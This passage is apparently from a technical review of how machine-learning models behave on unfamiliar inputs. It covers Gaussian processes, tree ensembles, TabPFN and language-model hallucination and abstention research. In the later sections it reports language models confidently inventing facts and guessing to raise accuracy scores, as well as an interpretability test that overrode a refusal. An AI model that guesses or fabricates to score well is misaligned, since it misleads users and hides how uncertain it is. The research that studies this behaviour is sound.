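They argue that a plausible constant is more dangerous because it arouses less suspicion, and the argument is convincing for models that output a single number. A 365-day limit would catch the hospital's 22-year forecast but not a 5-day one, and the 5-day figure alone doesn't show whether the network used the patient's records or ignored them.

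For a classifier with balanced classes, unlimited growth is harder to detect than reversion to the best constant prediction. Growth in the logits produces a probability of 99.99%, which looks just like a confident answer about a familiar image. Reversion spreads the probability evenly over the classes, which a simple threshold on the top probability can detect. If 90% of the training scans are healthy, however, the best constant prediction is itself a fairly confident "healthy", so reversion is also hard to detect.

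With the Gaussian likelihood loss, reversion widens the predicted spread, which warns users that the forecast may be wrong. If the spread instead shrinks towards zero, a wrong forecast looks precise. Which failure is easier to miss therefore depends on the loss and the mix of labels.

An error that is easy to notice can still do harm. The robot arm's extreme voltages would be obvious to anyone who looked, but the arm would already have moved. A constant, middling voltage might go unnoticed for longer but do less damage.

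## Defaults in Gaussian processes, tree ensembles and tabular transformers

Researchers have to run a neural network to find out whether its outputs revert to the best constant prediction. For some other learners, the default follows from the formula that produces the output, and it often differs from the best constant.

### Gaussian processes return to the prior mean

A Gaussian process starts from a probability distribution over functions. Before seeing any data, the user chooses a prior mean m(x), which is the value to expect at each input, and a kernel k(x, x′), which sets how closely the function's values at two inputs are related. A popular kernel is exp(−d²/2l²), where d is the distance between the inputs and l is a setting called the length-scale. For training data without noise, *Posterior Consistency for Gaussian Process Approximations of Bayesian Posterior Distributions* (2016)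 gives a formula for the prediction that we can write as

m(x) + Σ wᵢ k(x, xᵢ)

The weights wᵢ depend on the training data but not on the new input x. Far from every training input, all the kernel values are close to zero, so the prediction is close to m(x).

Suppose the hospital gives each patient a severity score, and the model was trained on one patient, who scored 9 and stayed 6 days. With a prior mean of zero and a length-scale of 1, it predicts 3.6 days for a score of 10, 0.8 days for 11 and 0.07 days for 12. With a prior mean of 5, the predictions for the same scores are 5.6, 5.1 and 5.01 days.

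Many users set the prior mean to zero, which makes the default zero. If they first subtract the mean label from every label and add it back to the predictions, the default becomes the mean label, which is the best constant under squared error. For the ten hospital patients, this changes the default from 0 to 5 days.

Ambrogioni (2023), in *Stationarity without mean reversion in improper Gaussian processes*, shows that predictions far from the training data return to the prior mean for every kernel that depends only on the difference between two inputs and fades fast enough to have a finite integral. The length-scale determines how far from the data this happens. It can also happen between two training points if the gap is wide enough. *Gaussian Process with dissolution spline kernel* (2024) fitted a process with a zero prior mean to dissolution curves, which should only rise. When the measurements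 at two neighbouring times were removed, the fitted curve no longer rose steadily, because the predictions in the gap moved towards zero.

The prior mean doesn't have to be constant. *Quantifying the Quark Gluon Plasma* (2021) shows a Gaussian process that learned a sloping wave from 15 points, but whose predictions returned to zero outside their range. The paper recommends using a different prior mean or a kernel that does not fade with distance. If the prior mean were a sloping line, predictions far from the data would follow that line and grow without limit.

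A Gaussian process can also estimate its default from the data. Ambrogioni derives the prediction when the user treats the overall level as completely unknown. With a kernel that fades with distance, the prediction far from the data is a weighted average of the labels, in which patients with similar scores each count for less. If two patients with nearly identical scores stayed 2 days and a third with a very different score stayed 8, the default is about 5 days, while the plain mean is 4.

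Ambrogioni objects to having predictions return to any average far from the training data. A pupil with very high marks in primary school will probably do better than average at college, so the last known value can be a better guess than the population mean. Ambrogioni proposes kernels that keep predictions near the value of the closest training point. In a test on share prices, three of these kernels had losses between 3.9 and 10.3, compared with 74 to 76 for three ordinary ones. Share prices suit this approach because they have no fixed level to return to.

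### Radial basis classifiers return to an even split

A radial basis classifier also uses functions that fade with distance. Hein and colleagues write the logit of class k as

fₖ(x) = Σ αₖₗ exp(−γ‖x − xₗ‖²)

where the sum runs over the training examples xₗ, the α's are learned weights and γ sets how fast the influence of an example fades. The formula has no constant term, so all the logits approach zero far from the data and softmax gives each of the K classes a probability close to 1/K.

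They prove that every probability is within ε of 1/K once the distance r to the nearest training example satisfies

r² ≥ (1/γ) log(A / log(1 + Kε))

Here A is the largest total difference between the weights of any two classes. With two classes, γ = 1 and A = 100, the probabilities are within one percentage point of 50% at distances of 2.9 or more. Raising A to 10,000 increases this threshold only to 3.6, so even very large weights cannot keep the classifier confident far from the training data.

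Even if 90% of the training scans are healthy, the classifier's default is 50% healthy and 50% tumour. Predicting 50/50 for every training scan gives an average cross-entropy of 0.69, compared with 0.33 for predicting 90/10. Adding a learned constant to each logit would let the classifier default to 90/10 if training made the healthy constant larger than the tumour constant by log 9.

### Boosted trees keep the value at the edge

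Gradient boosting adds up the outputs of many small decision trees. In its standard form, it starts from the best constant prediction under the chosen loss, though some software starts from a fixed number instead. With squared error, each new tree then predicts the remaining errors, and the algorithm adds that tree's output multiplied by a fraction called the learning rate.

A decision tree sorts inputs into groups, called leaves, by comparing features with thresholds. The outermost leaves have no outer limit, so an input far beyond the data falls into the same leaf as the most extreme training examples. *Statistical Foundations of Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (Nagler, 2023) defines a one-feature tree this way, with its first boundary at minus infinity and its last at plus infinity.

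Suppose the ten hospital patients have severity scores from 1 to 10, in order of their stays of 1, 1, 2, 2, 2, 3, 3, 4, 6 and 26 days. To keep the arithmetic simple, let every tree split them at the same two places. With squared error and a learning rate of 0.1, the predictions in days are:

| Number of trees | Scores up to 5 | Scores 6 to 8 | Scores 9 and above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
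| 1 | 4.7 | 4.8 | 6.1 |
| 10 | 2.8 | 3.9 | 12.2 |
| 100 | 1.6 | 3.3 | 16.0 |

Each tree removes a tenth of the remaining gap between a leaf's prediction and the average stay in that leaf. After 10 trees, 35% of the original gap remains, and after 100 trees, almost none. The model started at 5 days, but once finished it predicts 16 days for a score of 50, the same as for a score of 10, and 1.6 days for a score of −40. Stopping after a few trees would leave both defaults closer to 5, but the model would fit familiar patients less well.

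The loss still matters in the outermost leaves, because a fully trained leaf predicts the constant that minimizes the loss on its examples. Under absolute error, the top leaf could predict anything from 6 to 26 days, because any value in that range is a median for its two patients. Leaf size also matters, so if the trees could put the highest-scoring patient in a leaf alone, the default for high scores would become 26 days.

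When a tree ensemble uses several features, an extreme value in one column fixes only the outcome of the splits on that column. If a patient's severity score is already impossibly high, raising it further doesn't change the prediction, but the prediction can still depend on the patient's age. XGBoost's poor result on large proteins in Ziomek and colleagues' test is also consistent with trees' inability to continue a trend.

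Ambrogioni lists tree methods, nearest-neighbour methods and neural networks among the learners that do not return to a mean. The example above is consistent with this for trees, but the claim is too general for neural networks, since Kang and colleagues found reversion in image models.

### Tabular transformers and the collapse result

TabPFN is a transformer that makes predictions from tables. Its developers trained the second version with cross-entropy on about 130 million synthetic datasets (Zhang, Tan and colleagues, *TabPFN*, 2025). The user supplies a table of labelled rows and a new row, called the query. The network predicts the query's label in one pass without changing its weights, which is called in-context learning. *TabICL* (2025) introduces a similar model of the same name for larger tables.

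An ordinary network trained on the user's labels can store the best constant prediction in its biases. TabPFN's biases are already fixed when it receives the user's table, so any default prediction that depends on the table must come through attention, the operation that combines information from the table's rows.

Attention scores each row by its similarity to the query, turns the scores into weights with softmax, and averages the rows using those weights. If three rows score 4, 0 and 0, the first gets 96% of the weight. If they score 0.1, 0 and 0, the first gets 36% and the others get 32% each, so the result is close to a plain average.

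Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026), in *When to Trust a PFN*, use this to argue that all sufficiently distant queries receive the same prediction. (PFN stands for prior-fitted network, the family that includes TabPFN and TabICL.) The network computes several weighted averages over the rows in parallel, each in its own attention head. They reason that if no row resembles the query, the weights in every head become nearly equal, so the network's output approaches a single set of probabilities, q∞, that does not depend on the query.

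The proof shows that a constant prediction follows if the weights become nearly equal, but it doesn't show that distance makes them equal. The argument relies on Nagler's one-layer model, where the similarity score is the product of the query, a learned matrix and the row, so a larger query can make the weights less equal. For example, a head might score each hospital patient by 0.1 times the query's severity score times the patient's own. The patient who scored 10 gets 40% of the weight for a query of 5 and 99% for a query of 50. This head's default would come from the edge of the data, as a boosted tree's does. Nagler's theorems also assume bounded inputs, so they do not cover a query that keeps growing.

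The argument leaves out that Nagler's model also adds the query itself to the attention result before computing the output. Two queries far from the training data can therefore get different predictions even if their attention weights are all equal.

Nguyen and colleagues call their assumption an idealisation and say the result describes "the limit point of a trend", not any specific experiment. They note that typical benchmark shifts are far from the extreme case, and that Nagler's theorem covers one layer, while TabPFN and TabICL have several. They describe the mechanism as a hypothesis for these models.

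They also don't show that q∞ equals the label marginal. The plain average of the rows combines the average features with the average label, and the proof places no condition on how the fixed weights turn this mixture into probabilities. The average label does provide the information needed to predict the label frequencies, and predicting them is the right answer under the pretraining loss when a table's features are unrelated to its labels.

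If the collapse did happen, accuracy on distant queries would equal the fraction whose true label was the top class of q∞. A model that always answered "healthy" would be right for 90% of distant scans if they had the original mix of labels, and for 50% if half of them showed tumours. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that this could make a large shift harmless. In a dataset of incomes, for example, always predicting "low income" would usually be right for a group in which few people earn much.

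Their detector of harmful shifts depends on a weaker condition, that the internal features of unfamiliar queries are nearly at right angles to those of familiar ones. The detector briefly retrains the last part of the network to contradict the network's own predictions on a new batch while staying accurate on familiar rows. If accuracy on the familiar rows barely changes, the batch is probably unfamiliar. The researchers measured how much these two training goals conflicted and found the expected pattern in nine of ten datasets. This does not test the collapse, because the features of unfamiliar queries could be at right angles to those of familiar ones and still differ from each other.

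### What TabPFN does outside its data

Zhang and colleagues gave 31 evenly spaced points between −1 and 1, with a little noise, to the second version of TabPFN and to a Gaussian process, then measured each model's predictions from −4.5 to 4.5. Outside the range of the data, TabPFN stayed near the last observed label, while the Gaussian process soon returned to its prior mean of zero. The table compares these defaults with the best constant under squared error, calculated from the functions without noise.

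| Function | Best constant | Gaussian process | Edge values TabPFN stayed near (left, right) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line, x | 0 | 0 | −1, 1 |
| Quadratic, x² | 0.36 | 0 | 1, 1 |
| Step from 0 to 1 | 0.52 | 0 | 0, 1 |
| Zigzag | 0.28 | 0 | 0, 0 |

The Gaussian process matched the best constant only for the straight line, because that function averages zero. TabPFN's predictions for the line and the step differed between the two sides, which is evidence against it making the same prediction for all distant queries. The test used one input variable and numerical labels, while the collapse result concerns classification, so TabPFN might behave differently on classification tasks with many input variables. Its developers have since released versions 2.5, 3 and 3.5, which the researchers did not test.

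TabPFN's uncertainty also differed from that of the best constant. For the straight line, its 95% prediction intervals outside the data averaged 5.9 wide and contained 98% of new observations. A Gaussian with the mean and variance of the training labels would have an interval about 2.4 wide. For the quadratic, TabPFN's intervals averaged 11.9 wide but contained only 68% of new observations, because the true function reaches 20 at the ends of the range. The Gaussian process's intervals were 1.9 wide and contained only 8%. Far from the data, its variance returns to the prior variance, which the researchers had fitted to labels that lay mostly between 0 and 1.

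With only 11 points from the zigzag, too few for it to learn the pattern, TabPFN also predicted a nearly flat line inside the range of the data, while the Gaussian process roughly followed the zigzag. TabPFN's intervals there were wide enough to contain 99% of new observations, compared with 71% for the Gaussian process.

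## Language models on questions they cannot answer

The image classifiers in earlier sections learned from a single training set, so all its labels count towards their best constant prediction. A language model learns in two stages. In pretraining, it learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a vast collection of text. In fine-tuning, developers train it further on a much smaller set of examples, such as questions with good answers. A question is unfamiliar if it requires knowledge that pretraining did not supply. A fine-tuned model tends to respond to unfamiliar questions with the kind of answer that such questions had in its fine-tuning set.

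### Before fine-tuning

Pretraining uses cross-entropy, a proper loss, so the best output for a question gives each answer the probability it would have in the text, given what the model has learned. If a model has learned only that a person's birthday is a date, the best output spreads probability almost evenly over about 365 dates. This distribution reflects the model's uncertainty, but the user sees only one date drawn from it, which looks like any other answer and is almost certainly wrong.

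In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, an open model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the true date is in autumn. The model could still use the question's instruction about date format, and all three answers followed it.

They also prove a lower limit on such errors for arbitrary facts, which no pattern in the text would help a model to guess. With a probability of at least 99%, the error rate is no lower than

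s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here N is the number of training examples, and s is the share of them whose question appears only once with an answer. E is the smallest number of possible wrong answers to any question, which is 364 for birthdays, and δ measures how badly calibrated the model is. In Kalai and colleagues' summary of the result, if 20% of birthdays appear exactly once, a pretrained model should get at least 20% wrong. That holds only for very large training sets. With a billion examples, the formula gives 19% minus δ, but with a million it gives less than 8%.

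A model that answered "I don't know" to everything would make no errors, but its δ would be large, because the text it learned from usually gives an answer. Pretraining therefore makes a model less likely to say "I don't know", and a model that does say it must have learned to mostly in later training.

### The best blind guess

Suppose a fine-tuning set includes questions about the capital of France and the birthplace of an obscure painter. The model already learned in pretraining that Paris is the capital of France, so fine-tuning only has to teach it to give that answer in the right form. It never learned the painter's birthplace, but it can still lower its loss on questions like this by learning what sort of answer they usually get.

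Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, define the best such answer as

P_unf = argmin Σ L(P, sᵢ)

where the sum runs over the unfamiliar fine-tuning examples only. L is the fine-tuning loss, sᵢ is the target answer or reward for example i, and P is a distribution over answers that must be the same for every question. This is the formula for the best constant prediction, restricted to part of the data. Familiar examples drop out because the model can fit them one by one.

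Kang and colleagues call P_unf an intelligent "blind guess". They hypothesize that a model learns it during fine-tuning and defaults to it when later given an unfamiliar question. They limit this hypothesis to questions that resemble the fine-tuning examples in style, and expect nonsense in response to prompts unlike anything in the fine-tuning set.

They tested the hypothesis on Llama 2 7B, a small open model from 2023, using MMLU, a set of four-option exam questions. They measured how unfamiliar a question was by showing the pretrained model a few solved examples and recording the probability it gave to the correct option. A question counted as unfamiliar if this probability was below about 70%, which includes many questions the model would usually get right. Half of the fine-tuning examples were familiar and half unfamiliar.

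In one fine-tuning set, the target answers were split evenly among the four letters. In another, they were split evenly for familiar questions, but for unfamiliar questions half were B and half were C.

| Second fine-tuning set | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best constant over all examples | 12.5% | 37.5% | 37.5% | 12.5% |
| Best blind guess over unfamiliar examples | 0% | 50% | 50% | 0% |

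Both fine-tuned models favoured the correct letter on familiar test questions. As the questions became less familiar, the first model's predictions approached 25% for each letter, and the second model's approached 50% each for B and C. Only the second result can distinguish the hypothesis from ordinary reversion, because the two explanations imply the same constant for the first model.

The team then fine-tuned three models on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions with short answers. A question counted as unfamiliar if the pretrained model got it wrong in more than 6 of 12 attempts. The first model learned only from the true answers, and it gave more and more wrong answers to unfamiliar test questions. For the second, the team replaced the answers to all unfamiliar training questions with "I don't know", and the model increasingly gave this response to unfamiliar test questions.

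The third model was trained on just as many "I don't know" labels, but the researchers did not reserve them for unfamiliar questions. Its mix of responses was the same whether or not a question was familiar. Adding these labels to a fine-tuning set is therefore not enough. They must be attached to questions that the particular model cannot answer, and a question that one model cannot answer may be easy for another.

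"Blind" is too strong a word for the first of these models. Taken literally, the formula implies that the model would draw from the answers to all unfamiliar questions, so it might name a river when asked for a singer. Kang and colleagues counted only correct answers, wrong answers and "I don't know", so their results cannot show whether that happened. DeepSeek-V3's three dates suggest that models use what they understand about a question and guess blindly only at the rest.

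### How rewards set the default

Developers also fine-tune language models with reinforcement learning, in which the model generates answers and training makes the well-rewarded ones more likely. When the model doesn't know the answer to an unfamiliar question, its best guess is then the response that earns the highest average reward across such questions.

Kang and colleagues added a fifth option to MMLU that meant declining to answer. A right answer earned +2 and a wrong one −3. With four equally likely options, a blind guess earns on average

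0.25 × 2 + 0.75 × (−3) = −1.75

If abstaining loses 3 points, as a wrong answer does, guessing is better. If abstaining loses nothing, it scores 1.75 points more than guessing on average. The team trained one model under each scheme. As questions became less familiar, the model penalized for abstaining increasingly guessed at random, while the other increasingly abstained.

As with absolute error on probabilities, the best blind policy always chooses the option with the highest expected reward. When there is no penalty for abstaining, only one option is best. When abstaining loses 3 points and the four letters are equally common, always answering A earns the same −1.75 as guessing at random, so the rewards alone don't determine which policy a model will learn.

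As before, the two schemes had these effects on TriviaQA, where a blind guess is nearly always wrong. Under the first scheme, guessing there earns close to −3 on average, hardly more than abstaining, but the model still learned to guess.

Before reinforcement learning, the researchers fine-tuned both models to decline half the time on MMLU and 40% of the time on TriviaQA. This matters because reinforcement learning can only strengthen answers a model already gives occasionally, so even a large reward for "I don't know" would do little for a model that never said it.

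### Reward models that guess low

Checking every answer during reinforcement learning is often too slow or expensive, so developers train a second network, a reward model, to predict the score an answer deserves. Reward models also have a default prediction on unfamiliar questions. Kang and colleagues trained several to judge whether an answer was correct (1) or incorrect (0), and in every case half of the familiar training examples were correct. As questions became less familiar, the predicted reward rose towards 1 if all the unfamiliar training examples were correct and fell towards 0 if they were all incorrect.

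They argue that a default near 1 does more harm than a low one. If a reward model gives high scores to claims it cannot evaluate, training will teach the language model to make more of them. Low scores for such claims may lead the language model to omit some true details, but they don't reward it for making things up.

Their "conservative" reward model defaults to low rewards because of how the researchers collect its training data. They fine-tune a language model on the task, sample its answers, label them with an automated fact-checker, and train the reward model on the result. Both models start from the same pretrained network, so they are unfamiliar with the same topics. The language model's answers on those topics are mostly wrong, so the reward model's unfamiliar training examples mostly carry low rewards. The standard reward model in the comparison learned from GPT-3.5's answers, which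 could include true claims that Llama 2 could not check.

The two tasks were writing a short biography of a named person and describing the plot of a named book or film. The fact-checker split each text into separate claims and gave +2 for each true one and −3 for each false one. Under these rewards, including a claim raises the expected reward only if the claim is more than 60% likely to be true.

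| Average share of claims that were true | Biographies | Plots |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on reference texts only | 47% | 45% |
| Reinforcement learning, standard reward model | 53% | 54% |
| Reinforcement learning, conservative reward model | 64% | 80% |

The two models trained with reinforcement learning made about the same number of true claims, but the one with the conservative reward model made far fewer false ones, so it did not reduce false claims simply by writing shorter texts. When asked about *Sam and Friends*, an old puppet show, the model without reinforcement learning described a small yellow dog that lived with a boy named Jimmy. The model trained with the conservative reward said it was a series of short films featuring puppets.

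However, the comparison does not isolate the effect of the low default. The conservative reward model learned from Llama 2's own writing, which it also had to judge during reinforcement learning, while the standard one learned from another model's writing. The conservative model might have judged better for that reason alone. A fairer test would train both reward models on the same answers and change only the rewards on the unfamiliar ones. Kang and colleagues also note that their account covers entirely unfamiliar questions, while many real questions are partly familiar.

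### How a model separates familiar from unfamiliar

The blind-guess hypothesis holds only if something inside the network differs between familiar and unfamiliar questions. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando et al. found such a difference using sparse autoencoders, networks that break a model's activations down into many simpler features. When the model is asked about a film, city, player or song, certain directions in its activations indicate whether it recognises the name.

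Ferrando et al. could make a model refuse questions about things it had learned about, or invent facts about things it had not, by strengthening these directions. The autoencoders came from the pretrained model, but the directions also controlled refusals in the chat version. Ferrando et al. take this as a sign that fine-tuning repurposed an existing mechanism. That fits the blind-guess account well, since recognition comes from pretraining and fine-tuning determines what the model does when recognition is absent.

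*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) reports a related circuit in Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models. The circuit's default is "can't answer", and features for known entities switch it off. IBM's *Anthropic's microscope cracks open the AI black box* describes a test with an invented person, Michael Batkin. Claude declined to answer a question about him until Anthropic's researchers overrode the refusal by injecting signals of familiarity.

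Such a model needs no detector for unfamiliar names, because it declines by default. The image networks in earlier sections work similarly, with the biases dominating once the signal from the input fades. The circuit's weakness is that a minor author's name could be familiar enough to switch off the refusal even if the model hasn't learned where the author was born. According to IBM, known-entity circuits do sometimes override the refusal wrongly.

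### Neurons that adjust confidence

A language model also has a default at the much lower level of predicting the next token. Under cross-entropy, the best constant prediction gives each token a probability equal to its frequency in the training text. Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, compared these frequencies with the outputs of Pythia 410M, a small model with public training data. The less confident the model was, the closer its output was to the token frequencies.

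On its own, this correlation is weak evidence that predictions revert to the token frequencies. A confident prediction puts nearly all its probability on one token, so it is far from any spread-out distribution. Spreading out that probability would bring the prediction closer to the token frequencies even if it were moving toward a uniform distribution over the vocabulary.

Stolfo and colleagues provide better evidence with what they call token frequency neurons, which raise or lower each token's logit in proportion to the logarithm of its frequency. If a neuron added exactly these logarithms to equal logits, the prediction would match the token frequencies, much as the biases alone gave the label marginal in the earlier three-class example. The researchers fixed each neuron at its average activation and measured how much the model's loss changed. They then repeated the test while holding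 the logits constant along the frequency direction. The effect shrank considerably for some neurons, which means that much of their effect on the loss comes from changing the logits along that direction.

Unlike biases, these neurons respond to the input, so the model has learned to adjust how close its predictions are to the best constant, the token frequencies, and does not just drift there when a signal fades. When one neuron in Pythia is more active, the predictions move closer to the token frequencies, but unexpectedly, it does this by suppressing common tokens and promoting rare ones. This works because the model, on average, predicts common tokens even more often than they occur.

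Stolfo and colleagues also studied entropy neurons, which make predictions less certain without favouring particular tokens. The output of these neurons has almost no direct effect on the logits, but it lengthens the activation vector. The final normalisation layer divides by that length, so everything else in the vector shrinks and the logits move closer together. When GPT-2 Small processed repeated text, capping one entropy neuron at its usual level cut the entropy of the predictions by up to 70%. They found entropy neurons in models of up to 7 billion parameters.

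Shrinking the logits moves the prediction towards equal probability for every token. The prediction moves towards the token frequencies only if the model also adds a suitable learned bias after the final normalisation.

### Sparser activations on harder inputs

*Farther the Shift, Sparser the Representation* (Jin, Yin and colleagues, 2026) examines the last hidden state, the vector from which a model computes its next-token logits. The paper's main measure of sparsity is the share of the vector's squared length that lies in its largest activations. If ten activations are equal, each holds 10% of the squared length. If one is 3 and the other nine are 1, the largest holds 9/18, or 50%, so the vector is sparser.

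The vectors were sparser for harder mathematics problems, for questions with more answer options, for longer texts, and for passages that contradicted what the model had learned. The trend appears in averages over many questions but is noisy for single ones. Jin and colleagues report p-values below 10⁻¹¹⁷ on 10,000 mathematics problems, but with that many problems, a correlation of only about 0.23 would be enough to produce them.

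Despite the paper's title, most of these tests measure difficulty rather than distance from the training data. A 64,000-token document is harder to reason about than a short one, but its contents may be ordinary. The most direct test of shift used a network of 1.3 billion parameters trained on invented facts. After 2,500 training steps, the largest 5% of activations accounted for 29.6% of the squared length for memorised facts, 29.8% for new conclusions of a familiar kind, and 30.1% for out-of-distribution ones. Accuracy changed much more, falling from 81% to 63% to 38% across the same three groups. Smaller networks showed no clear trend in sparsity.

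The sparsity measure doesn't change when the whole vector is scaled, so the result isn't evidence for or against the idea that features shrink on unfamiliar inputs. It also doesn't show that outputs approach a constant, because a vector with a few large activations can produce a confident prediction as easily as an uncertain one.

### Why accuracy scores reward guessing

Kang and colleagues' first reward scheme gave +2 for a right answer and −3 for anything else. Adding 3 to each reward and dividing by 5 gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong answer or an abstention, without changing which behaviour gets the most reward. Benchmarks that report accuracy use this scheme. Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten influential benchmarks and found that nine marked answers right or wrong and gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, might still score "I don't know" below an answer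 with factual errors.

When a wrong answer scores the same as no answer, guessing can only raise a model's score. Kalai and colleagues argue that language models keep guessing because developers select and tune them by these scores. They propose subtracting L points for a wrong answer and stating the penalty in the question. Answering then raises the expected score only if the chance of being right exceeds L/(1 + L), which is 50% for a penalty of 1, 75% for 3 and 90% for 9.

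*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem using two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions.

| | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| GPT-5-mini, told that only right answers count | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |

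o4-mini answers more questions correctly than GPT-5-mini, but it also gives nearly four times as many wrong answers. If each error lost 1 point, o4-mini would average −0.56 and GPT-5-mini −0.05. When told in the question that only right answers counted, GPT-5-mini stopped abstaining and overtook o4-mini, which got 20.2% right under the same instruction.

The third row of the table also shows that GPT-5-mini had mostly abstained on questions it would have gotten wrong. When a sentence in the prompt changed its default from declining to guessing, it answered an additional 61.7% of the questions but gained only 5.8 points of accuracy, so about 9% of the extra answers were right. The default changed without any change to the model's weights, whereas an image classifier's default is fixed once training ends.

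Kalai and colleagues also tested Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 in February 2026, with the penalty stated in each question. All four abstained more as the penalty rose, but they all scored below zero with penalties of 3 and 9, so they would have done better by never answering.

These tests show that accuracy favours models that guess. They do not show that benchmarks caused the guessing, because they did not compare the same model trained under two marking schemes. Kang and colleagues made that comparison in a reinforcement-learning experiment, though only with a small model and two sets of questions. The model guessed when trained under the scheme equivalent to accuracy, and abstained when trained under one that did not penalise abstention.

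### Invented names and half-known facts

How often a model declines to answer depends heavily on the model and the kind of question. *Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment* tested 57 models in 2026 on 200 made-up microbe names, with a prompt that explicitly allowed "NA" for unknown species. The models answered "NA" 66% of the time and assigned properties to the non-existent species the other 34%. The rate of made-up properties ranged from 0.5% for GPT-5-nano to 92% for Llama 3.2 3B. GPT-5 answered "NA" 97.5% of the time.

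GPT-5 did much worse on SimpleQA. Its scores in Kalai and colleagues' test imply that, when the questions did not mention a penalty, it answered 49% correctly and 44% wrongly, and declined about 7%. The microbe test differed in its prompt, which offered a way to decline, and also in its questions. SimpleQA asks about real people and events, such as the years in which Santa Anna was vice president, and a model may well recognise the name without knowing the dates, whereas it cannot recognise an invented microbe. If refusal depends on a name being unknown, tests with made-up names will make a model look more cautious than it is on real but obscure facts.

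A model's wording also gives users little warning that an answer is wrong. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) found that models used hedges such as "I think" or "probably" in 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones. A hedge is therefore some evidence that an answer is wrong, but the models' wording distinguished wrong answers from right ones with an AUROC of only 56%, little better than guessing.

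Some of the prompts left out what the question referred to, so a model had to ask for clarification or pick a meaning. When the models answered anyway, they were wrong 52% of the time. They stated their assumptions or mentioned that something was missing in only 27 of 471 such answers.

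## How the default turns into an action, and how to choose it

A decision rule turns a classifier's probabilities into an action. If each of ten classes gets 10%, a rule that takes the top class will still name one, but a rule that answers only when the top probability is high will abstain. An engineer who wants cautious behaviour on unfamiliar inputs therefore has to choose the default prediction and the decision rule together.

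### The abstention experiment

Kang and colleagues let image models abstain, using the rewards from the opening section: +1 for the right class, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. They compared three systems.

| System | What the network learns to output | Decision rule |
|---|---|---|
| Reward prediction | The reward for each class and for abstaining, with squared error | Take the action with the highest predicted reward |
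| Standard classification | The probability of each class, with cross-entropy | Name the top class |
| Oracle | The probability of each class, with cross-entropy | Name the top class if its probability exceeds a threshold, otherwise abstain |

If the reward model reverts completely to its constant prediction, it abstains, because that prediction is −3.5 for every class and 0 for abstaining. The standard classifier never abstains, because no training image is labeled "abstain".

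Kang and colleagues calculated the oracle's threshold from the rewards. They also adjusted its probabilities using the shifted test data, which the other two systems did not have before the test. The adjustment, temperature scaling, divides all the logits by one number so that the probabilities match the classifier's accuracy more closely.

The test covered four of the datasets from the reversion experiments: CIFAR-10, OfficeHome and the two BREEDS datasets. On images like the training data, all three systems earned similar rewards. As the distribution shift grew, the reward model and the oracle abstained more often, and the reward model's advantage over the standard classifier widened. The gap between the reward model and the oracle was small by comparison.

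The standard classifier always answers, so its losses follow from its accuracy. If it is right a fraction a of the time, it earns an average of a − 4(1 − a) = 5a − 4 points per image. That is 0.75 points at 95% accuracy, zero at 80%, and −1 at 60%. Kang and colleagues wanted to show that the best constant affects what a system does on unfamiliar inputs. They did not expect their reward model to beat the best existing methods for abstaining.

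### The same classifier with a threshold

The classifier failed to abstain because of its decision rule. Kang and colleagues instead attribute the difference to the two constants, since the reward model's constant favours abstaining and the classifier's does not. Naming a class that has probability p earns 5p − 4 on average, which is positive only when p is above 80%. With an 80% threshold, the same classifier would abstain at its 10% default, with no change to its loss or weights. The oracle is a classifier of this kind, and Kang and colleagues treat its reward as the upper limit for the other systems.

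If both networks learned their tasks perfectly, they would take the same actions on every input. Under squared error, the best prediction of a reward is its expected value, which is 5p − 4 for a class with probability p and is above zero exactly when p is above 80%. The experiment changes both the loss and the decision rule, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the loss. Kang and colleagues would also have needed to test a classifier with a plain 80% threshold and no adjustment on the shifted data.

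The reward model might still abstain sooner in practice. Suppose the signal from the input fades evenly while the biases stay the same. If the reward model's top output starts at +1 on a familiar photograph and falls toward −3.5, it drops below zero once 22% of the signal is gone. If the classifier's top logit starts 10 above the other nine, its probability stays above 80% until the lead shrinks to about 3.6, when 64% of the signal is gone. Dividing the logits by 2 would lower that to 28%. Part of the reward model's advantage could therefore come from the classifier's overconfidence, which temperature scaling can reduce.

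A threshold works well on familiar images. *ShiftGuard* (Gogulapati, 2026) trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and used 1,000 held-out labelled images to choose a threshold on the entropy of its predictions, aiming for an error rate of at most 5% among the images it answered. The network answered 84.8% of the test images and got 2.05% of those wrong. Under Kang and colleagues' rewards, that would earn 0.76 points per image, compared with 0.65 for answering every image at the network's accuracy of 92.9%. So abstaining need not lower the score on familiar inputs if the penalty for wrong answers is large enough.

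The same rule gets worse as the shift increases. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) measured the gap between a classifier's accuracy on the inputs it accepts and the accuracy it would have if it ranked every right answer above every wrong one. The tests used CIFAR-10 photographs with five levels of corruption, and cancer images from a hospital that had supplied no training data. The gap widened with the shift, and the paper describes such classifiers as becoming "over-confidently wrong".

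Hendrycks and Gimpel's classifiers had average top probabilities of 77% and 91% on noise, so they would probably still have answered on many noise images with an 80% threshold. A cautious constant and a suitable threshold help only if the network's outputs move far enough towards the constant.

### When the default is to answer

Predicting rewards doesn't guarantee caution either. If one class makes up 95% of the training labels, the best constant prediction of the reward for naming it is 5 × 0.95 − 4 = 0.75. Abstaining earns 0, so a model that reverts completely to constant predictions will name that class for every input it cannot use. An experiment on balanced data cannot reveal this problem, because the constant prediction for every class is then far below zero.

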